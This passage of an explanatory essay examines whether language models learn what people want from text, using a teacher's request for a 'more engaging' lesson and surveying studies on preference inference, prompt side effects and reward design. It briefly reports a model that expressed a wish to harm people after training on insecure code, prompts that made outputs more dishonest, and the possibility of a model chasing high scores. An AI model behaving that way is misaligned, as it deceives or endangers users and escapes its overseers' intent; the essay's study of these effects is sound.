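Andreas tests the second premise on an artificial encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe the statements in set A, a third believe those in set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even statements that contradict each other. Each of 10,000 articles lists ten statements that its author believes, without naming the author. After training a small network to predict the articles, Andreas found that a linear probe could identify the author's type from the network's state at the fifth statement 98 percent of the time.

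That is probably close to the best possible result. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes both will draw all five statements from a single set in one article out of sixteen. Even a perfect guesser would mistake those articles for the work of an A or B author, so it would also be right about 98 percent of the time.

The network's record of the author also affected what it wrote. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for type-A articles, it produced type-A text 89 percent of the time. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found something similar in real text. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. The value of one unit predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote favourable or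 hostile reviews.

The third premise holds only if words in the prompt can do what these researchers did by hand. Andreas cites results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a neutral prompt, a model answered about 38 percent of them truthfully. The figure rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the questions.

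The same results make the fourth premise look weak. With the Professor Smith prompt, the model still got 42 percent of the questions wrong, because a prompt that selects a truthful writer doesn't supply the facts that writer would need. Similarly, the phrase "more engaging" might select a writer who wants to interest ten-year-olds but has little idea how. The premises support only the conclusion that the output is an attempt to serve the goal.

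Modern base models track goals in detail. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, but David secretly wants the same job. The model continued the story by describing David's dilemma and having him write a lukewarm reference.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what someone wants

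There is a mathematical reason to doubt that a network could ever learn what people want from a record of what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person's policy $\pi$ into two unknown parts, a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner is the rule that turns what the person wants into what they do, including every bias and mistake. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

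For any reward whatsoever, some planner fits, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward. Suppose a teacher opens every lesson with a puzzle. All of the following explanations fit equally well:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Wants interested pupils | Usually picks good means, with some mistakes |
| Wants nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
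| Wants to do exactly what the teacher in fact does | Always picks the best action |
| Wants to avoid everything the teacher in fact does | Always picks the worst action |
| Wants bored pupils | Fails at this exactly as often as the first teacher succeeds |

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. The three explanations in the middle of the table consist of that description plus a line or two of code, so they are about as short as possible. The last explanation adds only two minus signs to the first, so it is barely longer.

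The sensible explanation is probably longer than the three in the middle, because it has to include which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part but don't prove it. The rest of the result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-character name.

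Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about what other people want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

The same difficulty arises in inferring a language model's preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences and decision-making flaws from their answers to direct questions, then used both to predict the last round of several games, when there are no later moves to plan for. The models took more money for themselves than the estimates predicted. Either their preferences in the games differed from those in their answers, or the account of their flaws was wrong. A common remedy is to allow for random error,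 but this may not be enough. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the usual assumptions about such error are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

### Taking the assumptions from text

Armstrong later suggested that language models may already have the missing assumptions. People writing about behaviour often explain it as well as describe it, for example by saying that someone meant well, panicked or let a child win. A network that learns to predict these explanations also learns the assumptions behind them.

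Armstrong tried this on GPT-3 with two stories in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov makes the same poor queen move. When Kasparov is playing the computer Deep Blue for $700,000, GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win. When he is playing his young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her. Both answers are sensible, but two short stories are weak evidence.

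Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, ran a much larger study. In one task, a person chooses one of several sets of objects, and the model infers what that person likes. Across 47 such choices, GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's inferences at 0.97. In the other task, models predicted people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10, in 9,831 problems that people had already answered.

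The models did much worse on the gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the option that pays most on average. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that option and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Liu and colleagues point out that people also assume others are more rational than they really are. The models seem to have learned how people interpret each other, including the tendency to overestimate how rational others are.

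That is mostly good for Armstrong's purposes, since normative assumptions are part of how people interpret each other. A model that shares them should read a teacher's request roughly as a colleague would, but it may be no better than the colleague at predicting what pupils will do. These models were from 2024, and newer ones may differ. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that models' own answers to questions of preference become more human-like as the models get larger or more advanced, while advanced large models often answer questions of belief rationally.

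There may also be no single set of assumptions to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann note that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. A network trained on text from all these people learns several sets of assumptions, so the prompt has to indicate which one applies.

### What "more engaging" tells a listener

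Words can be evidence about a reward in a more direct way than behaviour, because the speaker usually chooses them to be understood. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, in *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), describe a *pragmatic listener*, who asks what a speaker must want in order to have said this and not something else:

$$P(w \mid u) \propto P(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Here $w$ is what the speaker wants, written as a value for each feature of the outcome, and $u$ is what the speaker said. $P(w)$ is how likely the listener thought each want was before hearing $u$, and $P(u \mid w)$ is how likely someone with that want would be to choose those words. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The same reasoning explains why "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that a few are left, since someone who had eaten them all would probably have said so.

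Suppose a teacher asks for a "more engaging" lesson, meaning more humour, more interaction or more sensation (explosions, sharks), and the listener begins with no idea which. The teacher could also have said "funnier" or "more dramatic". "Funnier" would identify humour with certainty, while "more engaging", taken literally, fits all three meanings and gives humour only a one-in-three chance. If speakers choose phrases in proportion to how well each conveys their meaning, a teacher who wants humour will say "funnier" three times out of four and "more engaging" once. Likewise, a teacher who wants sensation will say "more dramatic" three times out of four and "more engaging" once. A teacher who wants interaction has no better phrase available and always says "more engaging".

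| Wanted | Chance of saying "more engaging" | Lesson: before | Lesson: after | Assembly: before | Assembly: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Interaction | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Sensation | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

For the lesson, the phrase doubles the probability of interaction. In the last two columns, the teacher says the same thing about a talk to 300 pupils in the school hall, where exercises are impractical. The phrase triples the probability of interaction for the talk, but that probability starts so low that humour remains the best guess.

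Now suppose the teacher could also have said "more interactive". A teacher who wanted interaction would then say "more engaging" only a quarter of the time, as often as teachers with other goals, so the listener would learn nothing about the teacher's goal from hearing it. The inference therefore depends on which other phrases the listener thinks this teacher might have used. Sumers and colleagues warn that a listener with a mistaken idea of the speaker will draw the wrong conclusions.

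Their own speakers choose words both to be understood and to get the listener good results. In their experiment, 99 participants advised tourists picking mushrooms whose value depended on colour and pattern. They could give an *instruction*, such as "take the spotted red one", or a *description*, such as "blue is worth −2". Participants preferred instructions for tourists who would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions for those going on to patches that nobody could see yet. The teacher's "more engaging" is closer to a description, because the teacher says what is valuable and leaves the model to choose the changes.

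Sumers and colleagues then measured how well different listeners would choose in future patches after hearing one piece of advice. Always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75 on average, and picking at random would earn 0. A listener who took the advice literally earned 0.79, while a pragmatic listener who also had to infer how far ahead the adviser was thinking earned 0.94. The gain came mainly from instructions, which a literal listener can't apply to a patch without the mushroom named. A single remark still leaves much of the reward unknown to the pragmatic listener, even though the reward depends only on colour and pattern.

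In these experiments the researchers wrote the model of the speaker themselves. According to the pretraining argument, a language model learns both $P(w)$ and $P(u \mid w)$ from text, because its training data includes many requests along with how people interpreted them. It can behave as though it had done the calculation without doing it explicitly. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses an explicit calculation. A language model proposes what someone might prefer and estimates how likely the person's actions, such as walking towards a particular restaurant, would be under each preference. The method then updates the probability of each preference step by step.

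### Does predicting the next token involve a goal?

Richard Sutton, whose reward hypothesis appeared earlier, rejects the whole approach. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that next-token prediction isn't a substantive goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. He says language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so nothing could count as knowing it.

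The first of these points is compatible with the pretraining argument, which concerns the goals of the writers whose text the network predicts and doesn't require the network to have goals of its own. Andreas likewise denies that the encyclopaedia network as a whole has coherent beliefs, though it could write like an author who did. Training a network to predict can also produce behaviour that pursues a reward. Researchers have trained networks purely to imitate recorded histories of reinforcement learning programs improving at their tasks. Given new tasks, the networks also improved by trial and error, and sometimes did better than the programs they had imitated.

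Sutton's point about feedback is harder to answer. When Patel brought up models that solve olympiad mathematics, Sutton agreed that they can have the goal of finding a proof. But mathematical results can be checked. Nothing in the teacher's prompt checks whether pupils pay attention, and if they don't, the model doesn't learn from it. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and says that prior knowledge and learning should work together, but objects that the models' weights never change while people use them. On that view, pretraining could give the model a reasonable first guess about what "engaging" means, which nobody ever corrects.

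### Text that people call engaging

The word "engaging" appears in course advertisements, book reviews and websites that sell worksheets. Most people who use it are adults, and some are selling something. A model could learn which lessons people call engaging and still write lessons that bore children. The gambling results of Liu and colleagues show this kind of error, since the models matched what people believe others do better than what people actually do.

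One reply is that text also contains the judgments of people on the receiving end. Teachers write about lessons that failed, and the unit that Radford and colleagues found tracked the buyer's opinion, not the seller's. The prompt can also help select the better source. On TruthfulQA, the neutral prompt produced mostly popular falsehoods, and larger models did worse than smaller ones, but the model had enough knowledge to do much better when the prompt described a careful author. A teacher might get a better lesson by asking for one that kept a real class of ten-year-olds working. But a model can only draw on what somebody observed and wrote down. If every adult in the corpus wrongly believed that children love cartoon mascots, no prompt would correct the mistake.

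### An average author

A model trained on everyone's text might also give this teacher what teachers in general would want. The encyclopaedia's network mostly wrote articles that matched one of the two coherent types of author rather than a blend of both, which suggests that this isn't inevitable. It could identify the type because each statement added evidence. If the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, one statement from set A makes an A-type author 67 percent likely, and five in a row make it 97 percent likely. The old lesson, the pupils' age and the teacher's earlier complaints can provide similar evidence of what this teacher wants, which the words "more engaging" usually can't provide alone.

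If the prompt doesn't make clear what a goal means, the model has to guess, and current models may guess too uniformly. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, with little variation between runs of the same model. Choosing a goal freely isn't the same as interpreting someone else's, but models could plausibly be just as uniform there, and give a thousand teachers with different classes much the same lesson.

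The remedy is to treat the user's goal as uncertain and keep learning about it. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a system that keeps an explicit list of possible goals in words, with probabilities that it updates as the conversation continues. In the lesson example above, interaction had a probability of 67 percent, so a system that acted on it would have a one in three chance of rewriting the lesson in the wrong way. Asking the teacher one question first would take very little time.

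### What post-training contributes

Several of the samples that Andreas quotes came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. Perhaps annotators taught it what people want, and pretraining taught it only grammar and facts. This can't be true of the encyclopaedia and review networks, which had no instruction training. It is harder to tell with chat models, because users rarely see them without that training.

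Some goals need little post-training. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2* (2019), about 5,000 human judgements were enough to make a pretrained model continue stories in a positive or physically descriptive style. That is very few examples for learning what makes writing descriptive, so it seems more likely that the model could already recognise descriptive writing from pretraining and learned from the judgements that people wanted it.

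Marks and colleagues at Anthropic generalise this idea. They argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They point out that tools for picking out concepts in a base model's activations usually still work after post-training, so the concepts have mostly stayed the same. They also cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code, even though the code was the same. That makes sense if training changes the network's estimate of what kind of character is speaking, because writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest malice.

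On this account, pretraining could supply most of the meaning of "engaging", but post-training is still essential to make the model act on the request. A base model given "Make this lesson more engaging" might continue with a second request, or with a forum reply complaining about the first. The phrase alone doesn't reliably make it respond as a helpful teacher would. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, describes the Assistant before post-training as pure roleplay, which post-training then adjusts to be more knowledgeable and helpful.

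This division may not last. The forum version of the essay *The persona selection model* lists as an open question whether models will remain similar to characters from text as developers do more reinforcement learning. A model trained mostly by reinforcement learning might take "engaging" to mean whatever earned high scores, even if its understanding of the word was closer to the teacher's when pretraining ended.

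## What models do when given only a goal in words

If a model learned what "engaging" means during pretraining, adding "more engaging" to a prompt should change the reply roughly as people expect, without changing anything else. Researchers can test this by comparing what the model writes with and without the phrase in the prompt. A phrase's *operational meaning* for a model is the change it makes to the model's output. This can differ from the definition the model gives when asked.

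### Comparing phrases by their effects

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, looked for phrases whose effect on a model's output would surprise the person using them. Their 132 phrases for writing tasks make more than 8,000 pairs, and generating and judging texts for every pair would take a very long time. So their method, TED (thesaurus error detector), uses the network's internals to pick out the pairs worth checking.

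The model first writes a text with the phrase, such as an enthusiastic article about cats. The researchers then take the plain prompt, "write an article about cats", and calculate how the network's representation of it would have to change to make the enthusiastic article more probable:

$$v_w = \nabla_h \log p(o_w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the plain prompt, $o_w$ is the text the model wrote with phrase $w$, and $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the first token of the prompt. For each entry in $h$, the gradient $\nabla_h$ measures how quickly the log-probability would rise if that entry increased slightly. Jones and colleagues average these gradients over 100 prompts so that the result reflects enthusiasm more than the topic of any one prompt, such as cats.

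Two phrases have similar operational meanings if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. TED measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but if "engaging" had the vector (3, 4) and "sensational" had (4, 3), their similarity would be (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The researchers tested Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct. For Mistral, they counted two phrases as similar if their score was above 0.93 and dissimilar if it was below −0.1. For Llama, the thresholds were 0.98 and −0.5. The similar and dissimilar pairs form a thesaurus of how each model uses the phrases.

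The human thesaurus came from the judgments of ten people recruited online. For each of the similar and dissimilar pairs, three of them judged whether asking for one quality should make a text show more of the other. Only unanimous answers counted. In a cheaper version, a language model predicted what people would answer.

TED then looks for disagreements between the two thesauruses. If the model's vectors are similar but people wouldn't expect the connection, TED predicts an *unexpected side effect*, such as an insulting text when someone asks for a light-hearted one. If people expect a connection but the vectors are dissimilar, TED predicts that the expected effect will be missing. The paper calls this an *inadequate update*, such as a "thorough" report that is less detailed than an ordinary one. TED tests these predictions by having the model write texts for 100 prompts with and without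 the phrase, and having GPT-4 judge which text shows more of the other quality. A pair's success rate is the share of prompts on which the predicted change appears.

Asking Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" writing made its writing more dishonest 97 percent of the time, and asking it for "humorous" writing made its writing more inaccurate every time. Asking Mistral for "witty" writing made its writing more disrespectful 98 percent of the time. The table shows how many of the predicted side effects for Llama had success rates of at least 90 percent. The baseline uses pairs that the second thesaurus marks as unexpected, without using the vectors.

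| Task | Source of the second thesaurus | TED | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing articles, letters and so on | People | 57% | 10% |
| Writing articles, letters and so on | Language model | 40% | 7% |
| Editing its own answers to ethical questions | People | 57% | 7% |
| Editing its own answers to ethical questions | Language model | 23% | 0% |

(The paper's introduction reports the last row as the result for writing, but its results tables list it under editing.) The vectors contain information about what a phrase will do. Missing effects were harder to find, and none that TED predicted for Llama's writing reached 90 percent.

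GPT-4 judged only which of two articles was *more* dishonest, so the 97 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds. In the paper's example, an enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope presents water vapour on Mars as a "mind-boggling" finding, although astronomers have known about it since the 1960s. This is hype rather than a lie, but a science teacher still wouldn't want it. TED also searches for the worst pairs, so its success rates don't show how often an ordinary request goes wrong. Both models were small and date from 2023 and 2024.

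### The same question for newer models

*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B. It took 13 adjectives that developers often put in prompts, including "engaging", from 125 papers on chatbots. Each model replied to everyday remarks and practical questions with and without an instruction such as "be friendly", and the replies were about the same length. For each of the 13 qualities, a judge model then picked the reply that showed more of it.

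The instruction generally strengthened the quality it named, but it also changed other qualities. If asking for one quality had no effect on another, replies with the instruction would win about 50 percent of comparisons on the second quality. The win rate was at least 10 points above or below 50 percent for 59.1 percent of such pairs of qualities. Many of these shifts are what a person would want, since a friendly reply ought to seem more caring too, but others are trade-offs. In everyday conversation, the "friendly" instruction made replies from six of the eight models less professional, and Gemma 4 31B's friendly replies won only 16 percent of comparisons on professionalism.

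This side effect is much milder than dishonesty, but the result doesn't show that newer models have stopped exaggerating. All 13 adjectives described traits that developers ask for, so the judge never compared replies on dishonesty or rudeness. The study also used only first replies and relied on one judge model for its main results.

Cho and colleagues examined replies from a small Gemma model to see where the shifts came from. Its friendly replies added words like "wonderful", reassurance and good wishes, which also made them less professional. Its expert replies added alternatives and edge cases, which made them less efficient. In terms of an as-if reward, "friendly" corresponds to a higher reward for warmth and a lower one for formality, with the relative weights set by the model's training.

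The bundles aren't symmetric. In everyday conversation, "helpful" made replies more outgoing, but "outgoing" made them less helpful. TED can't represent this asymmetry because the cosine similarity of two vectors doesn't depend on their order. Jones and colleagues mention a similar problem with "intelligent", which always makes edited text more engaging, although "engaging" doesn't always make it more intelligent.

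A more detailed prompt can correct some of the side effects. For each model and setting, Cho and colleagues chose one pronounced side effect and added a correction to the prompt, such as "friendly but professional". Over the 16 cases, the correction moved the affected quality by an average of 28.5 points in the right direction, but weakened the requested quality by 13.5 points. They also used direct preference optimisation to train six of the models to give such replies without the correction in the prompt. This moved the affected quality about as far (29.8 points), but weakened the requested quality twice as much (26.9 points). A teacher who wants an engaging lesson that isn't silly can therefore ask for exactly that, though the lesson may be slightly less engaging.

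### Requests that go against habit

A judge model may interpret "friendly" the same way as the model being tested. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using qualities that a formula can measure: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The researchers asked models to rewrite texts with requests such as "make this slightly more formal", and scored each quality from 0 to 1.

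The request and the actual rewrite can then be drawn as arrows from the original text. Suppose a teacher asks for an easier text, and the model makes it easier by 0.3 but also less formal by 0.3. Chang and colleagues measure side effects by dividing the sideways part of the rewrite arrow, at right angles to the request, by the arrow's full length. Here that is 0.3 divided by 0.42, or 0.71. Llama 3.3 70B did best on this measure, with a median of 0.718, so in its typical rewrite the unrequested change was about as large as the requested one.

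Larger models were better at judging how much to change. The median error in the size of the requested change was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. But side effects hardly decreased with model size, and they were worst when the request combined qualities that don't usually go together. Llama 3.3 70B's overall error was 0.404 for usual combinations, such as harder to read and more formal, and 0.535 for unusual ones, such as harder to read and *less* formal. The formulas allow that combination, but the models seem to have learned that difficult texts are formal.

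Telling the models not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating four rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest measured error worked better. It brought Llama 3.1 8B's error down to 0.404, slightly below GPT-4.1's error of 0.429 on a single attempt. The small model could already write suitable texts but rarely did on the first attempt. In a simpler test with two qualities, training the small model with the measured error as an explicit reward reduced its error from 0.300 to 0.119.

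*Searching with Intuition* (Kaashoek, 2025), an MIT thesis, also distinguishes understanding a goal from being inclined towards it. Kaashoek had language models improve texts for objectives that ranged from intuitive to unintuitive. Success depended both on the model's intuition for the objective and on how well the objective agreed with the model's *priors*, meaning the outputs it already tended towards. A model may know what makes a lesson dull and still struggle to write a dull one, because almost all its training favours engaging ones. The goal "more engaging" probably benefits from agreeing with the model's priors. Kaashoek attributes the failures to the models' inability to make small changes that reliably improve the text, not to a poor search strategy.

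Kaashoek also found that a model can optimise an objective that nobody has explicitly described to it. So if a model improves after it is given a description, that doesn't prove the description caused the improvement.

Strong priors can even override a plainly stated fact. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked models to write *kernels*, short programs for graphics chips. A kernel's best settings depend on the size of its input, but stating the size in the prompt had no measurable effect, and the models used the same generic settings. For uncommon sizes, performance dropped sharply, and a conventional tuning program produced the better kernel about 70 percent of the time.

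In another experiment, the models were given only their earlier guesses and a numerical score for each, with no description of the goal. Averaged over three models, they beat CMA-ES, a standard search algorithm, on 82 of 100 artificial functions with many low points. They lost to it on 60 of 100 physics problems where the best solution was isolated. The models mostly tried small variations on the best guess so far, even when the prompt told them to explore systematically. If they revise prose the same way, a teacher who keeps asking for a more engaging lesson may keep getting better versions of the pizza lesson, when the best lesson would have been a trip to the playground with a tape measure.

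### What the request leaves out

The teacher asks for a "more engaging" lesson but doesn't state most of what they want. A colleague would assume the unstated requirements, which are that the mathematics stays correct and that the lesson suits ten-year-olds and fits into the period.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models correctly guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B answered the prompts, and a program or a judge model checked each answer against all 20 requirements, including the 10 the prompt had left out.

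In 41.1 percent of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, such as putting a summary at the beginning, at 70.7 percent, and fell to 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Leaving a requirement out reduced accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. The teacher can therefore probably rely on the model for tidy headings, but shouldn't expect it to notice that the pizza activity needs an alternative for a pupil who can't eat wheat.

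These assumptions also change from one version of a model to the next. One update to GPT-4o made its replies 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim. Across the updates that Yang and colleagues studied, models became more than 20 percent worse at meeting 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. If a model infers a reward function from the teacher's words, an update that the teacher never noticed can change which one it infers from the same words.

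Stating every requirement in the prompt helps only to a limited extent. As prompts grew from one requirement to 19, the models' accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19 percent, with the largest drops in smaller models. Developers also find it hard to predict which requirements they need to state. Models met 65.2 percent of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when the prompt left them out. Another option is for the model to ask for clarification. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a test in which follow-up exchanges helped coding agents fix more problems, but the agents had difficulty recognising ambiguous instructions.

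### Searching with the model's own comparisons

A model can also write many versions, compare them and build on the best. If its comparisons contain a usable reward, the final version should be better than a single attempt, even though nobody supplies a score.

Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Duel-Evolve* on 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems, using Gemma 3 4B, a small model, as both writer and judge. The model writes several solutions to a problem, then compares them two at a time. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, and the program discards the comparison if the two judgments differ. A Bradley-Terry model turns the remaining choices into a score for each solution, with an estimate of how uncertain that score is. The program spends further comparisons on solutions that might still be the best. It also shows the model six earlier solutions, mostly strong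 ones, with their scores, and prompts it to write 12 new ones, after which the cycle repeats.

Accuracy rose from 57 to 90 percent within ten cycles and eventually reached 94 percent, at least 20 points above the best competing method. Gemma's comparisons must therefore have contained information that was not reflected in its first answers. Using the same kind of comparison to pick the best of many independent answers helped much less, so it mattered that the model could build on the winners. This is an unusually direct case of a model's own preferences working as a reward, although an outside program turned them into scores and acted on them.

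On 99 programming problems, a larger Gemma model scored 37.4 percent with this method, over 12 points more than with either of two other methods that repeatedly improve answers. This is weaker evidence about goals given only in words, because all three methods also received the results of a few public tests. Both tasks have right answers, and recognising a correct solution is often easier than finding one. That may be less true of engaging lessons, where the judge has no calculation to check. Karlekar and colleagues warn that the method will amplify a judge's biases, such as a preference for confident answers, and that this may be worse when quality is subjective.

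Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, started from vaguer instructions. Their system, MADE, first has a language model split an instruction into yes-or-no questions. For example, "Is this chart good?" becomes questions such as whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. One model (GPT-4.1-nano in the text experiments) writes four solutions, and a stronger one, GPT-4o, answers the questions for each solution and comments on what is missing. The system keeps the best solutions, revises them using the comments and repeats this for three rounds.

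On a hard set of instructions with many constraints, the share of replies that satisfied every constraint rose from 72 to 95 percent. On software projects, MADE met 61.9 percent of the requirements, compared with 39.9 percent for the best of three existing systems. Its own first drafts had met 48.5 percent, so revision added about 13 points. But MADE fully completed only one of the 55 projects (1.82 percent), while its first drafts had completed two and the best competitor three. These differences are too small to rank the systems, but the results show that a solution can meet more requirements without becoming a finished product.

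Some of the improvement probably comes from the stronger judge rather than from anything the writer inferred. In a general test of abilities such as planning and reasoning, the average rating rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, but the ratings came from the same kind of judge that had guided the revisions, so the increase is weak evidence that a person would prefer the result. The experiment on drawing charts was more informative about the difference between written and numerical feedback. MADE scored 59.85 out of 100 with written comments and 54.30 when the writer received only the judge's numerical score. The writer can learn what to change from a comment such as "the title is missing", but not from a score of 0.8.

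### "Interesting" as a goal

Engagement is closer to interest than to correctness, and researchers have used language models to judge what is interesting since at least 2023. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) wanted a game-playing agent to keep learning worthwhile skills. Explicitly rewarding learning progress can trap such an agent in trivial variations, such as endlessly rearranging cutlery in slightly new ways. Rewarding novelty has a similar flaw, because the agent can keep producing results that differ only on the surface.

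Zhang and colleagues therefore asked GPT-3 which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent could already do. In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were extremely difficult. When GPT-3 labelled a task boring, the program made the agent a thousand times less likely to practise it. The agent learned better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. But GPT-3 could help with only a rough idea of what people find interesting, because the boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and the prompt included examples of how to choose.

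*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared how 63 people with experience of college mathematics and 12 models, including GPT-5 and o3, rated competition problems for interest, from 0 to 100. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 percent of the variation in people's average ratings, while the average ratings of one half of the participants accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the other half's. Some models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people's ratings did. However, there were only 18 problems, and two were controls. One control was "What is 28 + 13?", and including such an easy problem probably makes the agreement look better than it is.

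The models agreed less well with people in other respects. People's ratings of the same problem varied widely, while most models' ratings covered a much narrower range or a different one. Most people's ratings of interest and difficulty were only moderately related, but for reasoning models, one rating accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in the other. A tutor built on such a model might try to make a lesson more interesting by making it harder. When asked which features make a problem interesting, 48 competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad gave a wide range of answers, whereas most models gave nearly the same answers every time.

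The most worrying result for the fractions lesson is that Mishra and colleagues found models' ratings least reliable on problems written by models. A model that improves its own lessons needs to rate such text accurately. No model's ratings of these problems predicted people's well. The best correlation was 0.34, which accounts for only 11 percent of the variation and could be due to chance. Models can still write reasonably interesting mathematics, since participants gave the problems average ratings of about 59 to 63 once the researchers had removed the invalid ones.

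### Which goals models handle well

A goal in words works best when a reader can tell from the text alone whether the model has achieved it, and when achieving it fits the way people usually write. An example is "Use shorter paragraphs and begin each with a question." When a result can be checked but is hard to produce, as with a mathematical solution, the model can make up for a poor first attempt by comparing many attempts.

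Asking for a "more engaging" lesson is less safe but still workable. A current model will probably make the lesson livelier, since "engaging" names a familiar style and the model already tends to write that way. The style will also bring other changes, so the teacher has to read the result to check whether the explanation has become vaguer or the tone too silly. This takes a few minutes for a single lesson. A company that sends the same request for 10,000 lessons can't check them all by hand, and an update to the model may change the results without anyone noticing.

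Models handle a request less reliably when it combines qualities that rarely occur together, such as "more engaging, but as dry and precise as a textbook", or depends on a condition that matters for only a few pupils. Stating each quality or condition explicitly and checking it separately helps. The hardest goal to put into words is a lesson that will hold the attention of one particular class. Comparing drafts cannot show whether a lesson will do this, because that depends on how those pupils react.

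## Turning a description into an explicit reward

A company that wants 10,000 livelier lessons can't have a teacher read every draft. Instead, it can have a model turn "more engaging" into an explicit reward that scores each draft, then use that reward to choose among drafts or to train the model that writes them. The selection or training uses only the score, not the original description.

Researchers have built such rewards mainly by having a model judge finished attempts, write the reward as code, compare a sentence with a picture, or score attempts against written criteria.

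### A judge that answers yes or no

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 as the reward function for small game-playing agents. After each game, a program assembled a prompt from a description of the task, the user's objective, a summary of what the agent had done, and a question about whether this met the objective. The agent received a reward of 1 if GPT-3 answered "yes" and 0 if it answered "no".

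In one test, an agent called Alice learned to negotiate over books, hats and balls in a style the user wanted, such as "stubborn" or "versatile". The user conveyed the style with three example negotiations and short explanations. GPT-3 then judged whether Alice's negotiations fit the style, and its judgments served as the reward. They matched the researchers' definitions of the styles, which were not given to GPT-3, 90 percent of the time. After training, Alice negotiated in the right style 80 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for agents trained directly on the definitions. When a small classifier trained on the same three examples supplied the reward instead, Alice used the right style 33 percent of the time.

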